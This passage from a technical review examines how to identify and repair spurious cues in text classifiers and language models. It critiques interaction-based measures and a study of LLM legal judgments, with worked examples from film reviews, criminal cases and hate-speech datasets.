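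It also requires someone to know how a change would affect the correct label, which can't be learned by counting words and labels. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge. A formal definition in the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) also depends on such knowledge, because it starts from an attribute that someone must already have judged "non-predictive" of the label.

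Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer the distinction that best fits the Solaris review. They describe a word by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if another suitable word replaced this one, in texts that have both the word and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word would produce the label, in texts that have neither.

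Suppose that replacing "failure" would change the label of 552 of the 920 negative reviews, and that adding it to 1,000 positive reviews would make 300 of them negative. The word's probability of necessity is then 0.6, and its probability of sufficiency is 0.3. Both should be close to zero for "Spielberg".

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, which gives 0.7 for "failure". They admit that this may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of almost any word. More usefully, they divide spurious features by necessity. A model should ignore irrelevant features, such as a director's name, but use features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as the word "not", together with the rest of the sentence. "Failure" is also necessary but not sufficient. The first classifier is at fault because it ignores "glorious", which is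 necessary too.

Necessity can be misleading when several words in a text support the same label. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", replacing either adjective alone leaves the review negative, so each has a low probability of necessity, just as a director's name would. An investigator should replace such words together before calling one of them irrelevant.

The distinction also complicates testing. Testing an irrelevant word only requires changing it and checking that the prediction stays the same. Testing a necessary word requires texts whose correct label differs from the one the word suggests. Those texts must contain other words that reverse the meaning, and the model may fail because it processes those words incorrectly.

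Joshi and colleagues show this with sentence pairs that share most of their words although the first sentence does not imply the second. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI, but only 56.2% of those from HANS. For BERT, the figures were 82.5% and 12.9%. The HANS pairs often depend on grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so the models' apparent reliance on shared words may partly be unfamiliarity with the grammar. Similarly, a classifier that fails on "glorious failure" may give too much weight to "failure", or may never have learned how "glorious" changes its meaning.

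### A classifier of spurious and genuine words

Judging every word by hand takes time. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a second classifier to do it. They call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. Among the words in a simple film-review model, they counted "failure" and "boring" as genuine and "Spielberg" and "Seagal", the name of a martial-arts actor, as spurious. The model gave "Seagal" more weight than "failure", so a large weight doesn't show that a word is genuine.

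Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a simple text classifier and pick out the words with the largest weights.
2. For each sentence containing one of these words, find a sentence without it whose wording at that point is as similar as possible. The comparison covers five words on either side.
3. Compare the labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive review, and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. Two phrases about the direction of "spielberg" and "kevin" both came from positive reviews.
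4. Use the average difference in labels, the closeness of the matches and similar measurements to predict whether people would call the word spurious or genuine.

The researchers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the word classifier ranks a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.78 for film reviews, 0.66 for Kindle book reviews, 0.82 for Wikipedia comments and 0.69 for tweets. When the word classifier was trained on a different dataset for the same task, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74. These scores are good enough to decide which words a person should check first, but for film reviews the classifier puts more than a fifth of the pairs of spurious and genuine words in the wrong order.

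Some of these errors may come from the matching. Each label applies to a whole sentence, so two sentences that look alike around "refreshing" and "rare" may have different labels because of what comes later. The researchers blame many errors on words too infrequent to have good matches.

They then removed suspected words from the text classifier, starting with the most suspicious. On reviews where the spurious words pointed to the wrong label, the AUC rose by up to 20 points for films and 30 for books. On reviews where those words pointed to the right label, it fell by about 20 points. The second group was larger, so overall performance declined. A developer who removes an invalid cue therefore has to be willing to accept a possible drop in the classifier's score on ordinary data.

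For the Solaris review, the word classifier can show that "failure" resembles words that people consider genuine, but it classifies words one at a time and so cannot evaluate a missing exception. Two people labelled its training words, agreeing on 96% of them, so the classifier extends human judgement to more words but does not replace it.

### Judging interactions by their order

Some researchers have looked for signs of a bad pattern in the network itself. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, study the order of AND and OR interactions, which is the number of words in each. They call an interaction generalisable if it is common in both the training and test texts.

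They add up the strength of all interactions of each order (the number of words in the interaction). They hypothesise that generalisable interactions have a "decay-shaped" distribution, strongest at low orders and weaker as the order rises, while non-generalisable ones have a "spindle-shaped" distribution, strongest at medium orders. But a spindle can also appear simply because there are more possible groups of medium size. A 12-word review has 12 single words, 66 pairs and 924 groups of six, but only 12 groups of eleven. If random noise gives every group an effect of similar size, most of the total strength will be at medium orders.

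To test the hypothesis, the researchers followed several networks through training, including a small BERT on SST-2. While training and test errors stayed close, the networks' initial spindle-shaped distribution of noise changed to a decay-shaped distribution. When overfitting began and the two errors diverged, the newly learned interactions formed a spindle. Adding noise to the weights or inputs of image networks also produced spindles.

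These results describe averages over many interactions. Cheng and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that any particular interaction in either distribution will generalise or fail to generalise. A developer can use their method to look for signs that a network is overfitting, but not to determine whether the pattern "is a failure" generalises.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, propose a more direct test for individual interactions. They train a second network on the test data and examine the same input with both networks. An interaction counts as generalisable if it is strong in both and has the same sign. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) uses a similar criterion and finds that a network's performance declines as pruning (removing some of its weights) eliminates generalisable interactions. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries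 of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) reports that low-order and positive interactions generalise better than high-order and negative ones.

Testing whether a cue generalises doesn't show whether it is valid. If "Spielberg" predicts praise in both the training and the test reviews, two networks trained on them will probably both learn that cue, and it will count as generalisable. Bell and Wang found that failure to generalise is only one of several reasons for calling a correlation spurious.

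Filtering patterns by order could even favour the wrong one. "Is a failure" has three words, while the exception for the Solaris review has at least five, because it also involves "if" and "glorious". A developer who distrusted complex interactions would keep the crude cue and discard the exception that corrects it.

### Words that move together

In neighbourhood analysis, Chew and colleagues examine the model's internal representations of words instead of its outputs. Two words are neighbours if the model represents them with similar numbers. The researchers feed the model a word by itself and find its nearest neighbours, both before and after fine-tuning. If a neutral word ends up among words of praise or abuse, they take this as a sign that the model has learned a spurious cue.

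The researchers first planted cues by filtering the training data so that every Amazon review with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. In Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, they made every comment with "people" toxic in the same way. The neighbours of "movie" in RoBERTa included "film", "music" and "picture" before fine-tuning, and "flawed" and "disappointing" afterwards.

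The researchers summarise such changes in a spurious score:

score = (1/K) Σ |f(old neighbour) − f(new neighbour)|

Here f is the probability that a reference model trained on unfiltered data assigns to one of the two labels, and K, the number of neighbours, is 100. In a model trained on the filtered data, "movie" scored 67.4 and "people" 28.7, while "film", which had no planted association, scored 0.03. In a model trained on unfiltered data, "movie" scored only 0.09.

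The method is less accurate when nobody has planted a spurious pattern in the data. The researchers searched three ordinary datasets and asked three people whether each of the highest-scoring words was causally related to the label. In SST-2, the majority judged six of the top ten words and about half of the top 50 to be spurious. In each of the other two datasets, the majority judged five of the top ten and 40% to 43% of the top 50 to be spurious.

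One likely reason is that fine-tuning is supposed to move words' representations. A sentiment classifier should bring "failure" closer to other words of criticism, so if its old neighbours included "success", "failure" could get a high score even though the model had learned something sensible. The confirmed spurious words in SST-2 also include "not", which Joshi and colleagues would call necessary. People still had to decide which of the moved words were invalid cues.

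Chew and colleagues also developed a family of repairs called NFL, for "doN't Forget your Language", which limit how far fine-tuning can change the language model:

- NFL-F freezes the language model and trains only the final layer.
- NFL-PT freezes it too, but also trains some extra numbers that the model receives as a prompt.
- NFL-CO penalises changes in the representations of words.
- NFL-CP penalises changes in the model's weights.

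The table shows accuracy on test texts where the planted associations still hold and on texts that contain the planted words without those associations. It includes a comparison method that fine-tunes RoBERTa normally and then retrains its final layer on unfiltered data.

| Training method | Amazon: association holds | Amazon: association gone | Jigsaw: association holds | Jigsaw: association gone |
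|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| NFL-F | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| NFL-CO | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| NFL-CP | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| NFL-PT | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Final layer retrained on unfiltered data | 93.4 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 78.0 |
| Trained entirely on unfiltered data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

NFL-CP and NFL-PT are impressive repairs because they work without anyone identifying the spurious words. But the results only partly support the idea that moving words are "the heart of the problem". NFL-F cannot move any words, yet its accuracy on Amazon reviews still falls by 12.2 points when the spurious association disappears, so the final layer can learn the association by itself. NFL-CO kept the spurious score of "movie" lower than NFL-CP did (2.3 compared with 4.8), but was less accurate when the association disappeared.

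Limiting changes to the model might also make it harder to learn a legitimate exception. All the planted cues were irrelevant words, so the experiments don't show how NFL would affect a classifier that needs to learn how "glorious" changes the meaning of "failure".

### From outputs to representations

Zhang and colleagues wrote that their word groups reflect "representation flaws", but they calculated those groups from BERT's final scores. At least two faults could produce the same wrong score for the Solaris review. BERT might represent "glorious failure" and "miserable failure" so similarly that later steps could not tell them apart, which would be a representation flaw. Or it might represent them differently, but the final layer might give the difference too little weight, which would not be a flaw in the representation.

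An investigator could tell these apart by collecting positive and negative reviews that contain "failure" and retraining only the final layer on some of them. If the new layer classifies the remaining reviews correctly, the representation already contained the necessary information. In the Amazon experiment, retraining the final layer recovered 35.6 of the 42.3 points that separated ordinary fine-tuning from training on unfiltered data. Chew and colleagues stress that the representation was damaged, but most of the information needed for the right answer evidently survived.

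Zhang and colleagues did have a way to look inside the network. They replaced the output score with a measure of how closely an internal layer's response to a masked text matched its response to the full text:

v(S) = ⟨f_N, f_S⟩ / ‖f_N‖

Here f_N and f_S are the layer's lists of numbers for the full text and the masked text, and the brackets mean multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. In BERT, interactions measured this way became stronger from layer to layer. This is evidence about the representation, but only about the overall strength of interactions. The paper does not report using this measure to explain the three misclassified reviews.

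Finding a cue in a network's representations does not show that the cue is a flaw. When Joshi and colleagues erased information about shared words from RoBERTa's representations, accuracy fell sharply on the hardest group of sentence pairs. Erasing information about a planted "!!", which was irrelevant to the task, had little effect. Three training methods meant to reduce reliance on shared words left information about them at least as easy to extract as before. A model needs to represent "failure" to understand "glorious failure", so the word's presence in its representations is not in itself a flaw.

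A classifier's outputs are enough evidence for a claim about its behaviour. If the word "failure" regularly leads it to label reviews negative when the context makes the word affectionate, a developer can reasonably call that a flaw without knowing where in the network it arises.

### Questions to answer before calling a pattern a flaw

1. **What is the classifier for?** The answer determines which texts matter and which cues are legitimate. In specialised fields such as law, it may take experts to say which cues those are.
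2. **What exactly is the suspected rule?** The investigator should write down the version that the tests support, including any context in which the cue misleads.
3. **Would changing the cue change the correct label?** If it never would, the right check is an invariance test, which changes the cue and expects the same prediction. If it sometimes would, a sensitivity test is also needed, in which a minimal edit reverses the correct label and the prediction should follow. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes both.
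4. **What happens on all the texts that contain the cue?** The count has to include the correct predictions that would be lost without it, and the labels have to be right.
5. **What better rule could the classifier have learned?** It should be possible to learn from the available data and should make fewer errors on new texts. If no such rule exists, the remaining errors may be the price of a useful cue.
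6. **Who bears the errors?** If they fall mainly on one group of people, the pattern may be unacceptable even when it improves overall accuracy.
7. **Is the claim about behaviour or about the representation?** A claim about the representation needs measurements inside the network, and preferably a change there that corrects the mistake.

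## Having experts judge the patterns: a study of legal judgments

For *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked legal experts to mark the facts in criminal cases that should count towards a charge. They then used AND and OR interactions to measure how much language models relied on those facts. They first posted the study in 2024 as *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* and later published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

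The researchers explained only cases that the models had judged correctly, where a test of accuracy would find nothing wrong.

### Marking the facts

The study covers two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two legal models, SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. The cases came from two English datasets (one from the European Court of Human Rights) and three Chinese ones. The researchers randomly selected 100 cases for each task. In the detailed examples, they shortened the facts and asked for the charge in one word.

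Two lawyers with more than ten years of experience chose ten informative phrases in each case. The rest of the text stayed visible throughout, so each case had 1,024 masked versions. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then sorted the phrases into three kinds by majority vote:

- **Relevant** phrases contribute directly to the charge.
- **Irrelevant** phrases describe the circumstances but are not a reason for the charge.
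- **Forbidden** phrases are sensitive and misleading, such as the actions of a different defendant.

In one case, Andy and Bob deceive Charlie, and the three have an argument. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites Charlie, causing slight injuries. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. When asked what charge applies to Andy, SaulLM answered "assault" and BAI-Law answered "intentional injury". Both answers are correct in the legal systems concerned.

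| Label | Phrases |
|---|---|
| Relevant | chased, with an axe, bit, slightly injured |
| Irrelevant | morning, had an argument |
| Forbidden | hit, with a shovel, injuring, death |

At least 13 of the 16 annotators agreed on each of these labels. Agreement was high partly because the experts had picked simple cases to avoid disputes.

Some of the labels are still debatable because they depend on the two attacks being separate. In many legal systems, people who attack someone together can share responsibility for the outcome, so a court might consider the death when it charges Andy.

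### The reliable share

The output being explained is the log-odds of the model's answer, added up over the tokens (words or parts of words) that make up the answer:

v = Σ ln(p_t / (1 − p_t))

Here p_t is the probability of token t, given the case and the answer's earlier tokens. The researchers calculated the interactions among the ten phrases and kept those at least 5% as strong as the strongest one. They applied a different rule to each type:

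- An AND interaction is reliable if its group contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. Otherwise its whole effect is unreliable.
- An OR interaction is divided equally among its phrases. The part that goes to relevant phrases is reliable, and the rest is unreliable.

An AND interaction between "bit" and "morning" is therefore reliable, while one between "bit" and "death" is unreliable. An OR interaction of 0.2 between "bit" and "death" counts as 0.1 reliable and 0.1 unreliable.

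With R for the reliable effects and I for the complete ones, the reliable share is:

reliable share = (Σ|R_and| + Σ|R_or|) / (Σ|I_and| + Σ|I_or|)

The paper discusses six of SaulLM's effects on the score for "assault":

| Interaction | Effect | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | 0.47 | Reliable |
| "bit" | 0.33 | Reliable |
| "bit" or "slightly injured" | 0.10 | Reliable |
| "death" | −1.04 | Unreliable |
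| "with a shovel" | 0.93 | Unreliable |
| "injuring" | 0.19 | Unreliable |

These six alone would give a share of 0.90 / 3.06, or 29%. With all the strong interactions, the share was 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. Chen and colleagues conclude that SaulLM tended to memorise links between charges and sensitive words, such as words for weapons, and did not identify who had done what.

They report a similar result across the datasets. More than half of the interaction effects, measured by strength, were unreliable in both general-purpose and legal models. They present this as a warning about the models, not as a benchmark for ranking them.

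### What chance would produce

The paper compares the models with one another but gives no chance level for the reliable share. We can calculate one by assuming that the strength of an effect is unrelated to the experts' labels.

Four of the ten phrases in Andy's case are relevant, so 40% of single-phrase effects would be expected to be reliable. For AND pairs, the expected share is 31%, or 14 of the 45 possible pairs. Fifteen pairs contain no forbidden phrase, but one of those ("morning" with "had an argument") has no relevant phrase either. Larger groups are more likely to include a forbidden phrase, and only 60 of the 1,023 possible AND groups, or 6%, count as reliable. OR interactions of any size would average 40%.

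SaulLM's 41.5% is therefore close to what a model would score if it treated all single phrases alike. Such a model would have an unreliable share of at least 60% in this case, so a share of more than half doesn't show that a model favours bad reasons. This makes the headline finding less alarming in one respect. But the score is also hardly any evidence that SaulLM favoured the relevant facts, and it doesn't show that two fifths of the model's inference was sound.

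The chance level also varies greatly between cases. The next table adds two cases without forbidden phrases: a fight in which Andy punches Bob into a coma, and a robbery on a dark road.

| | Andy and Bob attack Charlie | Fight | Robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, irrelevant and forbidden phrases | 4, 2, 4 | 4, 6, 0 | 3, 7, 0 |
| Chance level: single phrases | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance level: AND pairs | 31% | 67% | 53% |
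| Chance level: AND groups of three | 17% | 83% | 71% |
| Chance level: all AND groups | 6% | 94% | 88% |
| Chance level: OR groups of any size | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Measured: SaulLM | 41.5% | 76.9% | 81.4% and 84.0% |
| Measured: BAI-Law | 44.5% | 77.0% | 78.9% and 87.1% |

The robbery has two figures per model because the researchers varied the victim's occupation. In both added cases, the models scored well above the chance level for single phrases and pairs. Most of the strong interactions involved few phrases, so this is fair evidence that the models favoured relevant facts in these cases. The scores can't be compared directly with the 41.5% from the first case, because forbidden phrases make larger AND groups less likely to count as reliable in that case, while larger groups are more likely to count in the other two.

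The same problem affects the finding that more than half of the effects are unreliable. Without knowing how many phrases of each kind each case contained, we can't tell whether the models did better or worse than chance overall.

An investigator could check this more exactly by reassigning the labels at random. There are 3,150 ways to distribute four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden labels among ten phrases, and the investigator could calculate the reliable share for each without running the model again. If only a few of these arrangements gave a share as high as 41.5%, the model's preference for relevant facts would be real.

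### Choices built into the score

The reliable share also depends on whether the researchers describe a pattern as AND or OR. Suppose a relevant phrase and a forbidden phrase each raise the score by 1 on their own, and the two together still raise it by only 1. If the researchers describe this as a single OR interaction, the reliable share is 50%. If they describe it as AND interactions, each phrase has an effect of 1 and the pair has an effect of −1. Only the relevant phrase's effect is reliable, so the share falls to 33%. The researchers follow the usual practice of choosing the description with the smallest total strength, a criterion unrelated to the law.

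The cutoff for strong interactions matters too. In the fight case, SaulLM's 50 strongest interactions had an average strength of 0.078 and the other 1,998 had an average of 0.005, so the strong ones add up to about 3.9 and the weak ones to about 10. Many of the weak interactions may be noise, but counting more of them could change the share considerably.

A more serious problem is that the AND rule can penalise correct inference. A model that judges Andy has to process Bob's actions to set them aside. Suppose "death" lowers the score for assault by 1 because it suggests a homicide, and the combination of "death" and "with a shovel" raises it by 1 because the shovel was Bob's. The measure counts both effects as unreliable, even though the second corrects the first, much as "glorious" should correct the effect of "failure" in the Solaris review.

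A more direct test would be to remove Bob's actions from the text and see how much the score for assault changes. If the score barely changed, the forbidden phrases would have little overall influence on the answer, even if their separate effects were large.

### Effects that cancel

The researchers also measured how far positive and negative effects offset each other:

conflict = 1 − (|Σ I_and| + |Σ I_or|) / (Σ|I_and| + Σ|I_or|)

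A value of 0% means that all the AND effects point in the same direction, as do all the OR effects. A value of 100% means that the effects of each type cancel out completely. Of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, 14 had values between 63% and 98%. The exception was SaulLM on the European court's cases, at 30%.

Chen and colleagues see this cancellation as a sign of ambiguity and write that such interactions often represent noise. They add that more reliable large models typically show less cancellation. The figures give little support for this, since the smallest of the four models has the lowest value, and that model scored 77% on the other English dataset.

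High cancellation can also occur in a model that handles language well. In the invented example, the model reads "never fails to impress" correctly, and the dividends for "never", "fails" and "impress" are −1, −2, 2, 4, −1, −1 and 2. They add up to 3, while their sizes add up to 13, so the conflict is 77%. The effects cancel because the phrase reverses the meaning of the separate words.

The reliable share also leaves out cancellation between positive and negative effects, because it counts only their sizes. SaulLM's effects for "death", "with a shovel" and "injuring" have a total size of 2.16 but add up to only 0.08 when their signs are included. A diagram in the paper shows the strong effects for the whole case. With signs included, the reliable ones add about 2.2 to the score for assault and the unreliable ones about 1.0, so by this count the relevant facts supplied more than two thirds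 of the net support for the correct charge.

The signed total also has a weakness, since two large errors that cancel in this case might not cancel in another. An investigator should report both numbers.

### Low-order patterns and legal reasoning

Most of the interaction strength in the study came from low-order interactions, which involve only a few phrases. Chen and colleagues compare this to a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order. They say this finding challenges the assumption that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning.

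The experiment cannot support such a broad claim because it tested only quick answers from four small models released by early 2025. In the detailed examples, the prompt ended with "The specific charge is", and the researchers measured the probability of the answer that followed. The models could not write out any reasoning first, although DeepSeek-R1 was designed to do so.

A low order also doesn't show that a model ignored the rest of the case, because the order counts only the ten chosen phrases. Names such as "Andy" and "Bob" were always in the input, so the first-order effect of "bit" could still depend on the model using the fact that Andy did the biting. Asking the same question about Bob would test this. If "bit" supported a charge of assault against Bob just as strongly, the model would probably be matching words to charges without tracking who did what.

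The cases were also simple. When Andy throws a punch and Bob falls into a coma, a lawyer may not need to combine many more facts to name the offence. To show that the models' patterns are too simple, the researchers would need cases where the right charge depends on several facts together.

Tests on reasoning tasks give more direct evidence. Zhang and Gray (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, split comparing a case with precedents into three stages: finding the distinctions between them, working out which side each distinction supports, and judging how much it matters. They found that models consistently used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. This may be because harder questions lead to more computation and more mistakes, so it doesn't show that longer reasoning is harmful. *LexGenius* (2025), a benchmark of legal ability, found that twelve models fell short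 of human experts, particularly in areas like legal reasoning and judicial practice. It describes one case in which the models relied on surface cues and ignored the core context.

Both results make the concern about shallow legal judgment more plausible, but neither shows that low-order interactions are the cause. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) instead uses human annotators and language models to rate the quality of models' reasoning about 30 recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Such ratings can reveal a bad legal argument, but a model may write a good argument that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

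The criticism of low-order interactions also conflicts with other work by the same research group. According to Cheng and colleagues, low-order interactions tend to carry over to new data, and high-order interactions that offset one another are a typical sign of overfitting. The legal paper also describes unreliable high-order interactions as often specific to one model and poor at generalising. If simple and complex patterns both count as faults, the order of a model's interactions can't show whether it reasons well.

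The two views are compatible, because a rule such as "an axe means assault" could work on most new cases and still be wrong whenever somebody else held the axe. But then the objection is to the rule's content, and the experts' labels are better evidence of a problem there than the number of phrases in the interaction.

### The judge and the volunteer

The robbery case contains the study's best example of a possibly harmful pattern. Andy, a judge, is walking home from work at night when two men follow him with a knife and take his belongings. The researchers asked SaulLM what crime the men committed, and its output was "robbery". When they changed Andy's occupation from "a judge" to "a volunteer", the output changed to "not mentioned".

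The victim's occupation should make no difference to this charge, so swapping it is a counterfactual edit that tests whether the model relies on it. The model's answer stayed the same for "a lawyer" and "a policeman" but changed to "not mentioned" for "a programmer". This is much stronger evidence than a reliable share, because the edit changed the model's answer and the test doesn't depend on any rule for classifying interactions.

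The interactions suggest how the occupation affected the score. By itself, "a judge" contributed 0.19 to the score for robbery. An AND interaction between the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the occupation changed from judge to volunteer.

The scoring rule counts this three-phrase interaction as reliable because "belongings" is relevant and the annotators had marked the occupation as irrelevant rather than forbidden. As a result, one of the effects that the researchers cite as evidence of bias counts in the model's favor. Marking occupations as forbidden would fix this. In an audit for discrimination, any personal characteristic that must not affect the outcome should probably be marked as forbidden too.

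Chen and colleagues describe the result as considerable occupation bias. If SaulLM regularly recognised crimes against judges more readily than crimes against volunteers, that would be a harmful pattern. But a test of five occupations in one short text is evidence only of an effect in that text. The three occupations that kept the answer "robbery" are all connected with the law, so those words may have made the model more likely to answer with a legal term, whoever the victim was. An investigator could test this by keeping the victim a volunteer and making a witness a judge instead.

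Some of the other evidence is weaker. In another case, replacing "lawyer" with "programmer" changed the model's answer from "larceny" to "theft", which are near-synonyms. With BAI-Law, replacing the judge with a policeman in the robbery case reduced the occupation's effect from 0.29 to 0.11, but that reduction matters in practice only if it can change a charge.

To show that the classifier relies on occupation, an investigator would need to swap occupations in many cases and compare the average change in log-odds with the change from harmless edits, such as replacing "Wednesday" with "Thursday". This test would need few expert annotations, since lawyers would only have to confirm that the occupation has no bearing on the charge.

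## Repairing the classifier and testing the diagnosis

Repairing a classifier also tests the diagnosis. If the classifier mislabels favourable reviews because it treats the word "failure" as negative in every context, then weakening that association should correct those errors without adding new ones elsewhere.

### Reading a before-and-after table

The table below gives invented error counts for a film-review classifier on 2,600 new reviews, before and after each of three alternative repairs aimed at the word "failure".

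| Test reviews | Number | Before | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with "failure" | 100 | 60 | 15 | 18 | 16 |
| Negative, with "failure" | 400 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 90 |
| Positive, with "mess" but not "failure" | 100 | 20 | 19 | 55 | 21 |
| All others | 2,000 | 120 | 121 | 124 | 122 |
| **Total** | 2,600 | 208 | 165 | 209 | 249 |

Repair A does what a correct diagnosis predicts. It removes 45 of the 60 errors blamed on "failure", and the other rows hardly change.

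Repair B corrects almost as many of those errors, but the classifier now misjudges 55 favourable reviews containing "mess", up from 20, probably because it has replaced one cue with another. Anyone who tested only reviews containing "failure" would count both A and B as successes.

Repair C makes the classifier ignore the word "failure" altogether. The classifier then does better on favourable reviews, which supports the diagnosis that the word was causing its errors on them. But the repair is still a bad one, because the classifier now misses 82 more of the critical reviews.

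The table should also include a control, because extra training can reduce errors for unrelated reasons. The developer can apply the same repair to an irrelevant word, such as "western". If that also cuts the 60 errors to about 15, Repair A's success does not support the diagnosis about "failure".

In *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a classifier trained on MNLI scored 59.0% on HANS, the test set on which shared words are misleading. Training it on texts rewritten in ways chosen by analysing its mistakes raised the score to 62.8%. However, training it on all 12 available kinds of rewriting, with no diagnosis, raised the score to 64.7%. The first gain is therefore weak evidence that the analysis had found the right patterns.

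### When one cue covers for another

New errors can appear after a repair even if the classifier hasn't learned a new cue. Alavi analyses a simple model that adds up the evidence for each label. Take a favourable review of a Spielberg film that contains the word "failure", and suppose the evidence for a positive label is:

- 2 from the rest of the review
- 1.5 from "Spielberg"
- −3 from "failure"

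The total is 0.5, so the classifier is right, but only because the director's name, an invalid reason, happens to support the correct answer. If a developer removes the classifier's reliance on "Spielberg", the total falls to −1 and the prediction becomes wrong, even though the weight of "failure" hasn't changed.

Alavi found the same effect in bird photographs with two planted cues, the background and a watermark. Removing a network's reliance on the background lowered its accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and removing its reliance on the watermark lowered its accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. But accuracy on the worst combination of cues rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background repair, 85.8% with the watermark repair and 98.2% with both.

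A new cluster of errors may therefore come from a second cue that needs repair, and doesn't necessarily mean the first diagnosis was wrong. In Alavi's simple model, removing a spurious cue never reduces performance on the worst-performing group. Nobody has proved this for a real text classifier, so the search for word groups is worth repeating on the repaired model's new errors.

### Four kinds of repair

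| Repair | What the developer needs | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or rebalance data | Texts in which the cue misleads, with checked labels | Writing and checking texts, then retraining | Edits that change the correct label |
| Penalise the explanation | A list of cues | Slower training | Weakening valid uses of the cue |
| Switch off internal features | Human judgements of each feature | Many hours of inspection | Features that mix good and bad patterns |
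| Retrain the last layer | A small set balanced by cue and label | Very little computation | The earlier layers may lack the needed information |

Some repairs combine these approaches. For example, Ravuru and Srivastava used UNMASK's rules to balance the data for retraining the last layer. The NFL methods of Chew and colleagues limit how much fine-tuning changes the model and don't require a list of cues.

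### Adding or rebalancing data

The developer finds or writes texts in which the cue points to the wrong label, adds them to the training data or gives them more weight, and retrains the classifier. In the earlier example, 920 of the reviews containing "failure" were negative and 80 were positive. Giving each of those 80 reviews 11.5 times the usual weight would balance the two groups.

This teaches the classifier that "failure" predicts nothing by itself, which isn't quite right and could lead to something like Repair C. Pairs such as "a glorious failure" (labelled positive) and "a miserable failure" (labelled negative) teach the missing exception more directly.

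Edited texts must still match their labels, because even a small share of mislabeled edits can greatly reduce accuracy. In Alavi's bird experiment, edited images corrected a network's reliance on the background. When 5% of the edits also replaced the bird without changing the label, accuracy on the worst group dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%. That network could still use the watermark as a cue. Networks trained with edits to both the background and the watermark tolerated more mislabeled edits.

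Balanced data can also improve one measure of a harmful pattern and worsen another. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on CivilComments plus copies of comments with the group names swapped. For race, this reduced the average change in the predicted label's probability when names were swapped in test comments from 3.17 points to 0.50. But the gap between the false-positive rates for comments about black and white people grew from 0.50 to 5.88 points, and the gap in false-negative rates grew from 10.04 to 18.45.

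These results are compatible. A classifier can give the same output for both names and still make more mistakes on comments about one group, because comments about the two groups differ in other ways. A developer who reported only the name swaps would have missed the difference in error rates.

### Penalising group names in a hate-speech classifier

A developer who knows which words the classifier relies on too heavily can penalise their influence during training. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) did this for group names in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. Their BERT classifier had flagged a *New York Times* sentence saying that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black".

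They used two collections. The Gab Hate Corpus, taken from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, has 24,353 training posts (2,027 hateful) and 1,586 test posts (372 hateful). The other, taken from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, has 7,896 training sentences (1,059 hateful) and 1,998 test sentences (246 hateful).

To find suspicious words, they first trained a simple word-counting classifier on Gab and picked 25 group names from its most heavily weighted words, including "muslim", "gay" and "women". They then explained BERT's predictions with a method called Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), which scores a phrase as follows:

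1. Replace the words around the phrase with alternatives suggested by a language model.
2. Record s, the score for "hate" minus the score for "not hate".
3. Replace the phrase with padding and record s again.
4. Repeat with other surroundings and average the differences.

φ(phrase) = average of [s(with phrase) − s(without phrase)]

Varying the words around a phrase separates the phrase's own effect from its interactions with those words. SOC also joins phrases into a tree, similar to the interaction trees described earlier, that shows how the score changes as phrases combine. On average across the Gab test posts, the 20 words that pushed BERT most strongly towards "hate" included "jews", "muslim", "islam", "mexican" and "homosexuality", as well as several slurs.

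Because high scores alone don't show that the names cause mistakes, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the 25 names in balanced numbers. They assumed that none was hateful, apart from quotations, so every article that a classifier flagged counted as a false positive. BERT trained on Gab flagged 22.2% of them.

The repair adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

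loss = ordinary loss + α Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers each group name w in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because the scores are squared, a name with a score of 2 adds 4α, while a name with a score of 0.5 adds 0.25α. Training therefore focuses most on reducing the largest effects.

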